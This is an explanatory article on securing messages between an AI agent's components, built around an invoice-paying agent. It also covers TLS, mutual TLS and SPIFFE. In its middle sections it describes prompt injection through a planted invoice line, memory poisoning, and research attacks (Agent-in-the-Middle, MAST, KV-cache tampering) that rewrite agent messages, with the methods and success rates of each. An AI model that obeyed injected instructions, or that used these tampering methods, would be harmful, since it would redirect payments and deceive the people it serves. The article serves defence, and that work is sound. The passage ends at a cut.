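# Encryption and authentication of messages between the components of an AI agent

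## The components of an agent and the links between them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, usually over many steps, to do a task that a person has set. Other parts of the system take in documents or sensor readings, store information between steps, and send emails, run code or make payments. The model and these other parts pass messages to one another, sometimes inside a single program and sometimes across the internet. Someone who can read the messages may learn secrets, and someone who can change them may be able to steer what the agent does.

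Encryption and authentication are the standard protections for messages between computers. Encryption hides the content of a message from outsiders. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it on the way. Both are much older than language models, and agents use the same techniques that protect web traffic.

### Components and harness

The agent design survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by five operations: perceiving, keeping state, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. Four components carry out most of these operations. The perception component turns raw input such as files, images and web pages into a structured form. The memory component stores information and returns it on request. The model chooses the next action, and the execution component carries it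 out.

Ordinary software called the harness ties these together. It builds the text that goes to the model (the prompt), stores state, and makes sure the model's requests are carried out. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, notes that a model keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the prompt. The model therefore cannot check an incoming message against its own memory of earlier ones, so a false record in the prompt looks much like a true one.

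The example throughout is a simple agent that pays a company's suppliers. An invoice for 4,800 euros arrives by email as a PDF. The perception component reads it and sends the harness a short record with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The harness looks up the supplier in memory, and the memory component returns the account number on file. The agent uses that number instead of the one on the invoice because invoices can be forged.

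The harness now assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the invoice record, the account number and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool "pay" and gives the supplier, the account and the amount of 4,800 euros as named arguments. According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), such a request is typically a snippet of JSON, a common text format for data. The harness parses the request, checks that the agent has permission to make it, and passes it to the execution component, which instructs the bank. The bank's confirmation returns to the harness and becomes part of the next prompt, and the model may then output a request to mark the invoice as settled.

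This last link is sensitive for two reasons. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a tool call may have irreversible effects, and that harnesses typically add tool results to the prompt without marking how far to trust them.

### Kinds of link

A link is any path by which one component's message reaches another. If all the components run in one process (one running program), the link is a function call, and the data stays in the memory that the operating system reserves for that process. An outsider would have to take over the process to interfere, and cryptography would then add little because the keys would be in the same memory.

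Separate processes on one machine communicate through channels that the operating system provides. A pipe carries bytes from one process to another. A local socket behaves like a network connection with both ends on the same computer. *Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao and colleagues, 2018) examined which of these channels an untrusted process can get into. Anonymous pipes and socket pairs were safe from the paper's attacks because one process creates both ends at the same moment, which gives other processes no chance to intervene. However, they only work between related processes, typically a parent and its child. A network socket on the machine's own address, known as localhost, is more flexible but more exposed. Any local process can connect to it, and any process can claim a free port numbered 1024 or higher before the genuine server starts. The operating system stops other processes from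 listening in on an established connection, but the two programs must check each other's identity themselves. Windows named pipes have a similar weakness because every user can reach the directory that holds them, and whoever first creates a pipe under a given name sets its access rules.

Components on different machines communicate over a network. They may send HTTP requests, as a web browser does, or keep a connection open to a database, or use a message broker, a server that collects messages from senders and delivers them to subscribers. Designers normally assume that there is an attacker between the two ends of these links.

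Two protocols have become common for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024 and Google proposed A2A in April 2025, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits.

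MCP allows more than one kind of link. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification's current revision, lists two standard transports. In one, the client (the agent's side) launches the tool server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it over standard input and output. In the other, the server runs independently and the client sends it each request as its own HTTP POST. The line-by-line format also works unchanged over Unix domain sockets and TCP connections, so a developer can move a tool from a private pipe to a network connection without changing the messages, though many more people may then be able to read or forge them.

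The Concurrent Modular Agent, a framework by Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), connects an agent's components over a network. It has no central loop. Each module is a Python function that runs on its own schedule and handles one task, such as perception, planning or action. Modules send each other text through MQTT, a lightweight protocol that works through a broker. They also share a vector database, which finds stored text by similarity of meaning and which they reach over HTTP. In principle, each module can therefore run on a separate host. The language models are outside services, so the agent has network links to the broker, the database and the model provider. Neither MQTT nor plain HTTP encrypts messages unless the operator adds encryption.

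Plantbot, one of the robots Maruyama and colleagues built this way, joins a living plant to a mobile base. A soil module writes sentences such as "The soil is dry" into the shared database. An action module reads recent context from it, decides whether to act, and produces motor instructions. Anyone able to write a false sentence into the database could therefore influence where the robot goes without tampering with its sensors, motors or models.

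### What cryptography can provide

A key is a string of bits that controls a cryptographic operation, and a system's security depends mostly on keeping the right keys secret. Encryption uses a key to turn a message into unreadable data that only someone with the correct key can decrypt.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a message. Anyone can compute it without a key, and finding two messages with the same hash is infeasible in practice. A hash sent with a message reveals accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because an attacker can change the message and compute a new hash. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key that sender and receiver share, so an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message.

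A digital signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The sender makes the tag with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag but not produce it. In a dispute over who created a payment order received by the execution component, a valid MAC can't show whether it was the harness or the execution component itself, since both hold the key. A valid signature points only to the holder of the private key.

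These tools serve four goals:

- Confidentiality: outsiders cannot read the message. Encryption provides this.
- Integrity: the receiver can detect any change. A MAC or a signature provides this.
- Proof of origin: the receiver can tell who sent the message. A MAC narrows it down to the holders of a shared key, a signature to the holder of one private key.
- Freshness: the message is new, and not a recording of an old one.

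It is easy to forget that a valid authentication tag does not show that a message is new. Suppose an attacker records a genuine order to pay a supplier 4,800 euros and sends it again the next day, which is called a replay. The message is unchanged, so its tag is still valid and the supplier gets paid twice. The usual remedy is for the sender to include a nonce, a value used only once, in the authenticated message. The receiver keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and rejects any message that repeats one.

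Encryption and authentication fail if the key is not secret. Bui and colleagues studied a version of the password manager Dashlane that encrypted every message between its browser extension and its desktop app, using a fresh nonce each time. But the program derived the encryption keys from that nonce and a constant that an attacker could look up in the extension's code.

Nor do the four goals include delivery. An attacker who controls a cable can always cut it.

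### Where an attacker may be

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) described the classic network attacker, a "saboteur" who can obtain any message on the network, alter or replay it, impersonate others, and take part as a legitimate user. They assumed that the cryptography is unbreakable and that each user's decryption key stays secret, and argued that a protocol can fail even then.

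In Dolev and Yao's first example, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with Bob's public key, and Bob confirms by returning the secret encrypted with Alice's public key. Both messages carry the names of the sender and receiver unencrypted. A saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own, and forwards it to Bob. Bob follows the protocol and returns the secret encrypted with the saboteur's public key, so the saboteur can read it. Encrypting the sender's name together with the secret in both messages fixes the protocol, but when Dolev and Yao added another layer of encryption to the fixed version, it became breakable again. Similarly, if an agent's memory component encrypts its answers but doesn't verify the requester's name, it can encrypt a supplier's bank details for a thief.

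Getting onto a local network can be easy. *Vesper* (2018), a paper on detecting man-in-the-middle attacks, mentions public Wi-Fi, an exposed cable or switch, and malware on a trusted computer as ways in. Once on the network, an attacker can use free tools to redirect other machines' traffic by corrupting the tables that map network addresses to devices.

An attacker may also run another process on the same machine. In 2018, Bui and colleagues showed that an attacker without administrator rights could empty a password vault by leaving a program running in the background from an ordinary or guest account. The version of RoboForm they tested on macOS served its browser extension over localhost without authentication, so any local process could request the list of stored items and then each item. An agent whose memory or tools listen on an unauthenticated localhost port has the same flaw. Hostile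 code that an agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment, can likewise send any message over the socket that leads back to the harness.

Some gateways, proxies and brokers between components decrypt traffic and encrypt it again before passing it on. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, which gives guidance on the links between model, retriever and tools, suggests an API gateway as a single entry point where an operator can manage traffic and enforce policy. It also recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection prove their identity with certificates. The two can be combined, but messages are then encrypted separately on each side of the gateway, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can read all of them. The same is true of the broker in the Concurrent Modular Agent.

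Last, the attacker may control a component itself, through its code, its keys or its behaviour. The component has valid keys, so its false messages pass every cryptographic check and the other components go on accepting them. Designers of internet protocols have traditionally set this case aside. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, quotes long-standing guidance to assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel but has not compromised the computers at either end. The guidance says that protecting against a compromised end is "extraordinarily difficult", but that good design can limit the damage.

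The table shows what an attacker could gain at each link of the invoice agent if the link had no protection at all.

| Link | Typical form | By reading | By altering, adding or repeating messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world to perception | Email, file upload | The invoice | A forged invoice, or a real one with added text |
| Perception to harness | Function call, pipe, local socket | Supplier and amount | 4,800 euros becomes 48,000 |
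| Harness to memory and back | Database connection, HTTP | Suppliers' bank details | The attacker's account replaces the supplier's, for one payment or, if written to the store, for all later ones |
| Harness to model | HTTP to an outside provider, perhaps through a gateway | The whole prompt, with instructions and retrieved records | False facts or new instructions in the prompt |
| Model to harness | Reply to the same request | The decision | A tool call that the model never made |
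| Harness to execution | MCP over a pipe or HTTP | Payee, account and amount | A different payee, or the same payment twice |
| Execution to harness | Reply to the tool call | Confirmation of payment | A false "failed", which may prompt a second payment, or a false "paid", which hides a missing one |

### Prompt injection

The table's first row includes an attack that needs no access to the agent's internal links. Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. On the invoice, it could be a line in tiny print saying that the supplier has changed banks and telling the model to update the records and pay the new account. The attacker only has to send an email. The perception component transcribes the line correctly, the harness puts it in the prompt, and the model may follow the instruction. Every MAC and signature along the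 way is valid because each component did send what the next one received.

Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, list unauthorised tool use and data theft among the results of such attacks. They also describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a malicious record into the agent's long-term store, where it influences later decisions. If the invoice agent does update its records, the next payment will go to the attacker even if the invoice is genuine. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore advise developers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary, controlling access to it and checking whatever is retrieved from it.

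## What happens when messages are altered, and how exposed deployed links are

Prompt injection arrives in material that an agent was already going to read. An attacker on one of the agent's internal links has more freedom, because they can rewrite a message after an honest component has sent it. Several research groups have measured the damage this does, most of them in multi-agent systems, where language models with their own roles work on a task by sending each other text. An attacker can reach the links between these agents in the same ways as the links between the components of a single agent. Other researchers have scanned the internet and public code to see how well developers protect deployed links.

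### Rewriting the messages to one agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker can only intercept the messages going to one victim agent, and cannot change the agents themselves, the other links, or any tools or databases. The attacker knows the task, but not how the agents connect or which models they use.

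The attacker uses a language model to tamper with messages. The model reads each intercepted message, judges how far its previous instruction advanced the attacker's goal, and writes a new instruction that fits the conversation. The victim agent replies in its usual role, and its reply spreads the attack to the other agents.

He and colleagues built their test systems in two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with GPT-4o behind every agent and behind the attacker. They arranged the agents in four ways:

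- Chain: three agents, each passing its work to the next.
- Tree: two pairs of "child" agents discuss the question and report to two parents, who settle the answer between them.
- Complete: three agents who can all talk to each other.
- Random: four agents with new connections for every question.

The attacks had two goals. Targeted attacks aimed to make the system produce a particular wrong output. For multiple-choice questions, this was a letter four places after the agents' answer (E instead of A), and for programming tasks, it was an extra function that records the names of files in the users' directory. Denial-of-service attacks aimed to make the system refuse to help.

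In the main experiment, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time under every condition. The table gives some of the success rates for AutoGen, in percent.

| Task and goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, targeted | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Physics questions, targeted | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval programming tasks, targeted | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
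| Biology questions, denial of service | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |

The arrangement of the agents matters most when the other agents can see that something is wrong. An answer of "E" to a question with four options is easy to notice, and in the complete structure the honest agents can challenge it. In a chain, the agents after the victim receive only what the victim passes on. In the tree, the attacker controlled the link to one child and had no further influence once the children had reported to their parent. An extra function in a working program is easier to overlook, which probably explains why the targeted attack on programming tasks did well in every arrangement.

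The attacker's position can matter even more. When He and colleagues moved the attack from a child agent to a parent in the tree structure, its success rate on the biology questions rose from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the complete structure, it rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when they attacked the third agent to speak instead of the second. The other agents have little chance to correct a late message. The invoice agent is a chain, and its last link is the most dangerous because the bank will not question an account number changed on the way to the execution component.

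The figure of 40% depends on a persuasive attacker. He and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker's instructions and used the most forceful, which claimed authority and allowed no argument, in the main experiment. With the mildest version, targeted success on the biology questions under AutoGen fell to 19.5% in the tree and 13.6% in the complete structure. The Camel results are harder to use because the figures for the tree and the complete structure are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

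He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems for writing software. Attacks on MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever of four agents they targeted. In ChatDev, attacks on the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer never worked, while attacks on the programmer succeeded in 60% to 69% of cases. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, so an agent that may only discuss what kind of product to build has no way to pass on malicious code.

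A fixed format would give the invoice agent less protection. It would stop an attacker from adding a paragraph of instructions to a payment order, but not from changing the amount from 4,800 euros to 48,000, because both amounts fit the format.

### Small changes over several rounds

Agent-in-the-Middle is easy to spot because its messages contain open arguments for something strange. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a subtler attack, MAST (Multi-round Adaptive Stealthy Tampering), which makes small, harmless-looking edits over several rounds of conversation. In one example, the attack altered quantities in the agents' discussion of a physics question during the first two rounds. It made no edits in the third, but the agents carried the error forward and agreed on a wrong answer.

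MAST uses a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to plan the attack. The model selects an overall goal to suit the task, and in each round it either selects a target and a change or leaves the messages alone.

To train this planner, Yan, Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a state of the multi-agent system, and each branch is a possible next step in the attack. The search repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

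v + c · √(ln N_parent / N),

where v is the average harm estimated for the branch so far, N is the number of visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the node above, and c is a constant, here 0.6. The first term favours steps that have worked and the second favours steps that the search has rarely tried. After each simulated step, GPT-4o estimates how much harm it did.

The researchers paired steps from the same state that differed clearly in estimated harm. They then trained the planner on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better step in each pair. They did this in three rounds, each with 600 tasks and about 20,000 pairs. The training took about four and a half hours in total on four A100 graphics processors, so an attacker would not need a large budget.

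A separate step makes the edits hard to notice. The attack identifies the original message's subject, verb, object, tone and format, and writes a changed version in the same style. It then compares the two versions using embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. Their similarity must be at least 0.80 for the main parts of the sentence and 0.92 for the whole message, on a scale where 1 means identical. If no edit passes both tests, the message goes through unchanged.

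With Llama-3.1-70B behind the agents, MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the task and how the agents were arranged. Another language model checked every message for tampering. MAST's resulting stealth score was 67.5% to 82.6%, so the detector still caught a fair share of its edits. Agent-in-the-Middle scored 12.1% to 48.5%. Training the planner had the largest effect on MAST's success rate, which was only 32% to 36% without it.

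The comparison between the two attacks is not quite fair, because MAST chooses its own goals while Agent-in-the-Middle had fixed ones. Yan, Zhou and colleagues counted a success when the attacker's goal appeared in the final output, so an attacker who can pick an achievable goal will succeed more often.

The MAST tests partly replicate the earlier work on a different model. Averaged over the three levels of persuasion, the targeted Agent-in-the-Middle attack succeeded on biology questions in 71.5% of cases in a chain, 57.8% in a flat discussion and 47.6% in a hierarchy, much the same order as before. MAST, however, did best in the hierarchy on the most complex tasks. This suggests that a layered design gives less protection against an attacker who can choose among several links and has several rounds to work in.

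### Tampering with MCP traffic and with vectors

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, tested 17 kinds of attack on three products that connect to tools through MCP: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor. They ran each attack 15 times on each product. Two of the attacks, man-in-the-middle and rebinding, target the protocol itself. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between the client and server intercepts and changes their messages. In a rebinding attack, the attacker switches a web page's domain name to point at the user's own computer, so the browser sends the page's requests to a local MCP server.

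Yang and colleagues report that the protocol's core weaknesses affected all three products, but prompt injection never worked on Claude Desktop and always worked on Cursor.

Their formal rule for a secure protocol is that an endpoint accepts a message only if an authenticated peer sent it and nobody changed it in transit. A MAC or a digital signature can enforce this rule. The two defences they added to the products were instead guards that monitor an agent's interactions for harmful behaviour while it runs. On average, these guards stopped fewer than 30% of attacks.

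Agents in some newer multi-agent systems communicate without text. As a language model processes text, it stores vectors for that text in a key-value cache. One agent can pass this cache to the next, which saves the time needed to write out the reasoning and read it again. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker could tamper with these handovers.

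The researchers ran each problem twice, once normally and once with hostile text added, and kept the cases where only the second run went wrong. They used the differences between the two runs' internal vectors to find a direction, d, associated with failure. In a new run without hostile text, they then changed a vector z to z + αd, where α sets the strength of the change.

The main tests used four agents built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The system normally solved 87.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. When Wang and colleagues altered the cache on its way from the agent that criticises a plan to the agent that refines it, accuracy fell to 2.7%. On a set of science questions, tampering with another handover reduced accuracy from 91.0% to zero. Changes to an agent's own internal state usually did less harm than changes to what it handed over.

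These figures come from the strongest settings found in a search, and from the most elaborate of three ways to calculate the direction. Simply averaging the differences instead left accuracy on the mathematics problems between 37.2% and 88.5%, depending on the link. The attacker also needs access inside the system, for example through a compromised server that stores or forwards the caches. A filter that looks for suspicious text would not work on such a message, because it contains no text. A MAC would work normally, because it authenticates bytes regardless of their meaning.

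### Newer models and cryptographic defences

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. In tests by He and colleagues, agents resisted better when they ran on a stronger model, but a stronger model also made the attacker more effective. Yan, Zhou and colleagues repeated their attack, MAST, on agents running GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded in 63.1% to 86.3% of cases, although the rate was up to 18 percentage points lower than in the same tests on Llama. The exact percentages may therefore be a poor guide to current systems. A better model might notice an odd argument or a mistake in physics, but a false reply from the invoice agent's memory has no visible flaw for it to detect.

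Neither group tested a cryptographic defence. He and colleagues discuss monitoring every message or restricting its format. Yan, Zhou and colleagues recommend signing messages and sending them over an authenticated connection, checking their content, and having several agents confirm important actions, but they did not measure how well any of these would work.

Signatures or MACs would stop these targeted attacks if receivers checked every tag. The attacker in this set-up controls a link but has no keys, so receivers would discard every altered message, however carefully MAST had worded it. The attacks could work again if the attacker stole a key or took over a component that has one. Even without a key, the attacker could still deny service by blocking or corrupting messages.

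All of this assumes that the attacker already has access to the link. According to He and colleagues, ordinary eavesdropping techniques are enough to gain it. Yan, Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker controls some of the links and monitors the system over a long period. They also note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly pass messages by function calls or between local processes, so the risk arises mostly when developers spread a system over several machines.

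### Authentication on public MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked at links that do cross the internet. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 addresses that might belong to MCP servers. They sent each one the message that opens an MCP session and counted the 7,973 that answered correctly as live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

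Of these servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a fixed token or API key, a secret string that the client sends with its requests. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve a program's access to an account without giving the program a password. The first MCP specification, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The March 2025 revision made OAuth the required framework for authentication over HTTP, and many servers may not yet have been updated to comply.

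Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers that make up the 40.55%, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The survey did not cover servers behind firewalls or on private networks, where a company would normally keep something like a payment tool.

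The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail. In OAuth, the user logs in and approves the request, and the login server sends a one-time code to an address that the program has registered. The program exchanges this code for an access token, which it shows with each later request. Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw in this process, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws in total. The commonest were:

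- Open registration (114 servers). Anyone could register a new program and give any address for receiving the code.
- Weak protection of the code (81 servers). A program should begin by sending the hash of a random secret and later reveal the secret to redeem the code, so that a stolen code is useless by itself. These servers let programs skip this step or use an insecure version of it.
- Missing information for the user (72 servers). The approval page did not show where the code would go.
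- Unchecked addresses (28 servers). The server would send the code to an address other than the registered one.

Six servers also accepted the same code twice, which allows replays.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment tool had the first of these flaws. An attacker could register their own program, with an address they control, and send the company's accountant a link to the real login page. The accountant logs in and approves what looks like a routine request. The code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then call the "pay" tool as if they were the accountant. This can work even if every connection is properly encrypted, because the attacker doesn't need to alter any messages in transit.

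The finding that all 119 tested servers had flaws can't be generalized to all 2,428. Zhou and colleagues could only test servers that let programs register automatically, and open registration is itself the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, and those servers may well be better run than the rest.

### Cryptographic mistakes in MCP code

In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the code of MCP servers rather than their behaviour on the internet. They collected 9,403 servers from GitHub and several public registries and analysed them with their own tool, MICRYSCOPE.

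The tool translates code from different programming languages into a common form and finds the calls to cryptographic functions. It then traces where the keys, random values and other inputs come from. This tracing has to account for the way a model using MCP may combine two functions that the programmer never connected. For instance, one function might shorten a password into a weak key, and another might encrypt a file with whatever key it receives. The tool then checks the results against eight rules about common mistakes.

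Only 720 of the servers contained any cryptographic code, and 142 of these (19.7%) misused it. The researchers checked all 142 by hand and found no false alarms. They also checked 100 servers the tool had not flagged and found mistakes in five, so the true figure is probably a little higher. In Mcpmarket, the largest registry, 30 of the 89 Python servers with cryptography misused it, compared with 17 of the 112 JavaScript servers with cryptography.

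The most common mistake was encryption without integrity protection. For example, the widely used cipher AES in counter mode combines each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one, without needing the key. An attacker who knows the position and value of the amount in a payment order can change it to another amount of the same length. A MAC over the encrypted message would reveal the change. Other frequent mistakes were using outdated hash functions such as MD5 and random number generators that always start from the same value.

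Some servers had the key itself in their published code. Yan, Zhang and colleagues found one that contained a working key for Google's Gemini models, which any reader could have used at the owner's expense. Another server, for the administration tool 1Panel, proves its identity by sending an MD5 hash computed from a fixed word, its API key and the current time. MD5 is a poor choice, and the hash also does not cover the request itself, so anyone who can read one request could attach its hash to a different one for as long as the server accepts the timestamp.

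Yan, Zhang and colleagues argue that MCP leaves developers to provide authenticity and confidentiality themselves. The other 8,683 servers are not necessarily unprotected, because a server that a client starts as a local subprocess may need no encryption, and a remote one can rely on its HTTPS connection. The study counted any use of cryptography, including for stored passwords and files, so not all 142 mistakes affect messages. It did not check whether connections were encrypted.

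### How often an attacker could alter messages

Neither survey counted the links on which an attacker could change messages. Zhou and colleagues assumed that every encrypted connection was secure and examined who could open one. Their 40.55% is the share of public servers that accept commands from strangers, which is a separate weakness from links that allow tampering. The success rates of Agent-in-the-Middle and MAST therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to deployed agents. They apply only once an attacker has reached a link without effective protection or controls an intermediary that decrypts the traffic.

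An attacker would not need to alter messages to exploit many public servers. To redirect a payment by altering messages, an attacker has to get between the harness and the payment tool and wait for a genuine order. But if the tool accepts calls from anyone, the attacker can connect to it directly and send their own order.

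## Transport encryption: how TLS protects a link and where its protection ends

The tampering attacks in the previous section work only if someone can change a message on a link without the receiver noticing. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the usual way to prevent this. It encrypts everything two programs send each other over a connection and lets each side detect changes. HTTPS is HTTP sent through a TLS connection, so an agent that calls a model provider or a remote tool over HTTPS already uses TLS. The IETF published the current version, TLS 1.3, in 2018.

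TLS protects one connection between two endpoints. Whoever controls an endpoint can read and change the messages there, and in an agent the connection may end well before the messages reach the component that acts on them.

### Setting up a connection

Suppose the invoice agent's harness runs on one server and its payment tool on another. Before the harness can send an order, the two programs must agree on secret keys over a network that an attacker may control.

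The harness and the payment tool use Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a shared secret. Both know a public value g. The harness picks a random secret a and sends g^a, and the tool picks a random secret b and sends g^b. The harness then computes (g^b)^a and the tool computes (g^a)^b, both of which equal g^(ab). An eavesdropper can record g^a and g^b, but the calculations use a mathematical group (today usually the points of an elliptic curve) in which nobody knows a practical way to compute g^(ab) from those two values.

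On its own, the exchange doesn't stop an attacker in the middle, who could run one exchange with each side and pass the messages along. TLS therefore ties the exchange to a certificate, a file that links a name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. The handshake goes as follows:

1. The harness sends g^a, a random value, a list of the ciphers it supports and, normally in plain text, the name of the server it wants.
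2. The payment tool replies with g^b, its own random value and its choice of cipher. Both sides can now compute temporary keys, and they encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The tool sends its certificate. It also uses the matching private key to sign a hash of all the handshake messages so far.
4. The harness checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the name is the one it meant to reach, that the certificate is still in date, and that the signature is valid.
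5. Each side sends a MAC over the whole handshake. If an attacker has changed anything, such as deleting the stronger ciphers from the list, the MACs won't match.

The signature in step 3 covers both g^a and g^b, so an attacker who substitutes their own values would have to forge it. Copying the public certificate doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the private key needed to sign. This protection depends on the check in step 4. Developers sometimes switch that check off to get rid of an error message during testing, and if they forget to switch it back on, the harness will encrypt its payment orders for whoever answers the connection.

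The two sides then derive the keys for the actual data. They turn g^(ab) into a master secret and compute

traffic secret = Derive(master secret, label, hash of the handshake),

where Derive is a one-way function built from a hash and the label is different for each direction. Each traffic secret gives an encryption key and a starting value called the IV. The hash of the handshake includes both sides' random values, so every connection has new keys. The two directions also have different keys, which stops an attacker from reflecting a message back to its sender.

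A full handshake adds one round trip between the two machines before the first request can go out, on top of the one that opens the underlying network connection. An agent that keeps its connections open has this delay only once for each connection, while one that opens a new connection for each tool call has it on every call.

### How TLS protects the data

TLS cuts the data into records of up to 16,384 bytes and protects each one by authenticated encryption, which hides a message and produces an integrity tag in one operation:

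(ciphertext, tag) = Seal(key, nonce, header, plaintext).

The header stays readable, but the tag covers it. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the record if the result differs from the tag it received. This prevents the bit-flipping attack on unauthenticated counter mode, in which an attacker without the key could change the amount in an encrypted order.

The nonce also protects the order of the records. Each side counts the records in each direction, starting from zero, and combines the count n with the IV:

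nonce = IV XOR n,

where XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The count never travels over the network. Suppose the harness sends a payment order as record 7 and an attacker sends the same record again. The payment tool now expects record 8, so it computes a different nonce, the tag fails and the tool closes the connection. The same thing happens if the attacker swaps two records or removes one from the middle. A record from yesterday's connection fails because the keys have changed. An attacker can still cut the connection, but a normal ending includes an authenticated closing message, so the receiver can tell a complete exchange from a truncated one.

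With the usual ciphers, this adds 22 bytes to each record: five for the header, one for the content type and 16 for the tag.

TLS does not prevent two kinds of repeated message. First, TLS 1.3 optionally lets a client that has connected before send data with its first message, under a key saved from the earlier connection. The server has not yet contributed anything new to that key, so an attacker may be able to record the first message and send it again. A payment tool should therefore refuse orders sent with the first message. Second, if the connection breaks after the tool has paid but before the confirmation arrives, a harness that retries automatically will send the order again over a new, valid connection. TLS can't detect this duplicate, so each order needs its own identifier for the tool to check.

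### Forward secrecy

Some attackers record encrypted traffic, hoping to get the key later. In older versions of TLS, the client could choose a secret and encrypt it with the server's public key, so anyone who later stole the server's private key could decrypt every recording. TLS 1.3 dropped this method. The server's private key now only signs the handshake, and both sides delete a, b and the session keys when they no longer need them. This gives the link forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the payment tool's private key next year can't use it to read this year's orders.

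Forward secrecy doesn't protect future connections. The thief can impersonate the payment tool until its certificate expires or clients stop accepting it. Forward secrecy also depends on Diffie-Hellman remaining hard to break. A large quantum computer could recover g^(ab) from a recording, so browsers and large web services have begun to combine the exchange with a second one designed to resist quantum computers. This risk matters more for suppliers' bank details, which may stay the same for many years, than for a message that is worthless by tomorrow.

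### Mutual TLS and names for components

In ordinary TLS only the server has a certificate. The harness can verify that it has reached the payment tool, but TLS doesn't identify the harness to the tool. Most services therefore identify the client by an API key or an OAuth token sent with each request. Anyone who gets a copy of such a secret, for instance from a log, can generally use it.

In mutual TLS, the server asks for a certificate during the handshake, and the client sends one and signs the handshake with its own private key. The key never leaves the client, so an eavesdropper can't copy it from the traffic. The tool certified adds mutual TLS to agents, and its guide *Integrate with A2A* points out that each side then knows the other's verified identity before they exchange any A2A messages. Mutual TLS doesn't replace tokens, because a certificate identifies the calling program, while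 a token can record what a particular user has allowed that program to do.

Public certificate authorities mostly certify domain names, which many internal components lack. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software, gives each component a name in the form of an address. The invoice agent's memory could be named spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent/memory. Here, company.example is the trust domain, whose certificates all come from the company's own authority, and the company chooses the path that follows.

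A component needs a way to prove its identity without already having a secret. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, a small service on each machine checks the component's identity. The component connects to the service through a local socket. The service gets the caller's process, user account and container from the operating system and compares them with a list that the company maintains. If they match, the component receives a private key and a certificate with its name.

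These certificates last an hour by default, and the service renews them automatically. A thief who copies a key can use it only briefly, unless they still have access to the machine and can get the next one. But the operator has to run this extra service, and if it stays down for longer than the certificates last, the components can no longer connect to each other.

The names in certificates are useful only if receivers have rules about what each named component may do. The payment tool should accept orders from the harness and refuse them from the perception component, even though both have valid certificates. Because the harness's name doesn't show why it placed an order, a payment order caused by prompt injection would still pass this check.

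### What MCP and A2A require

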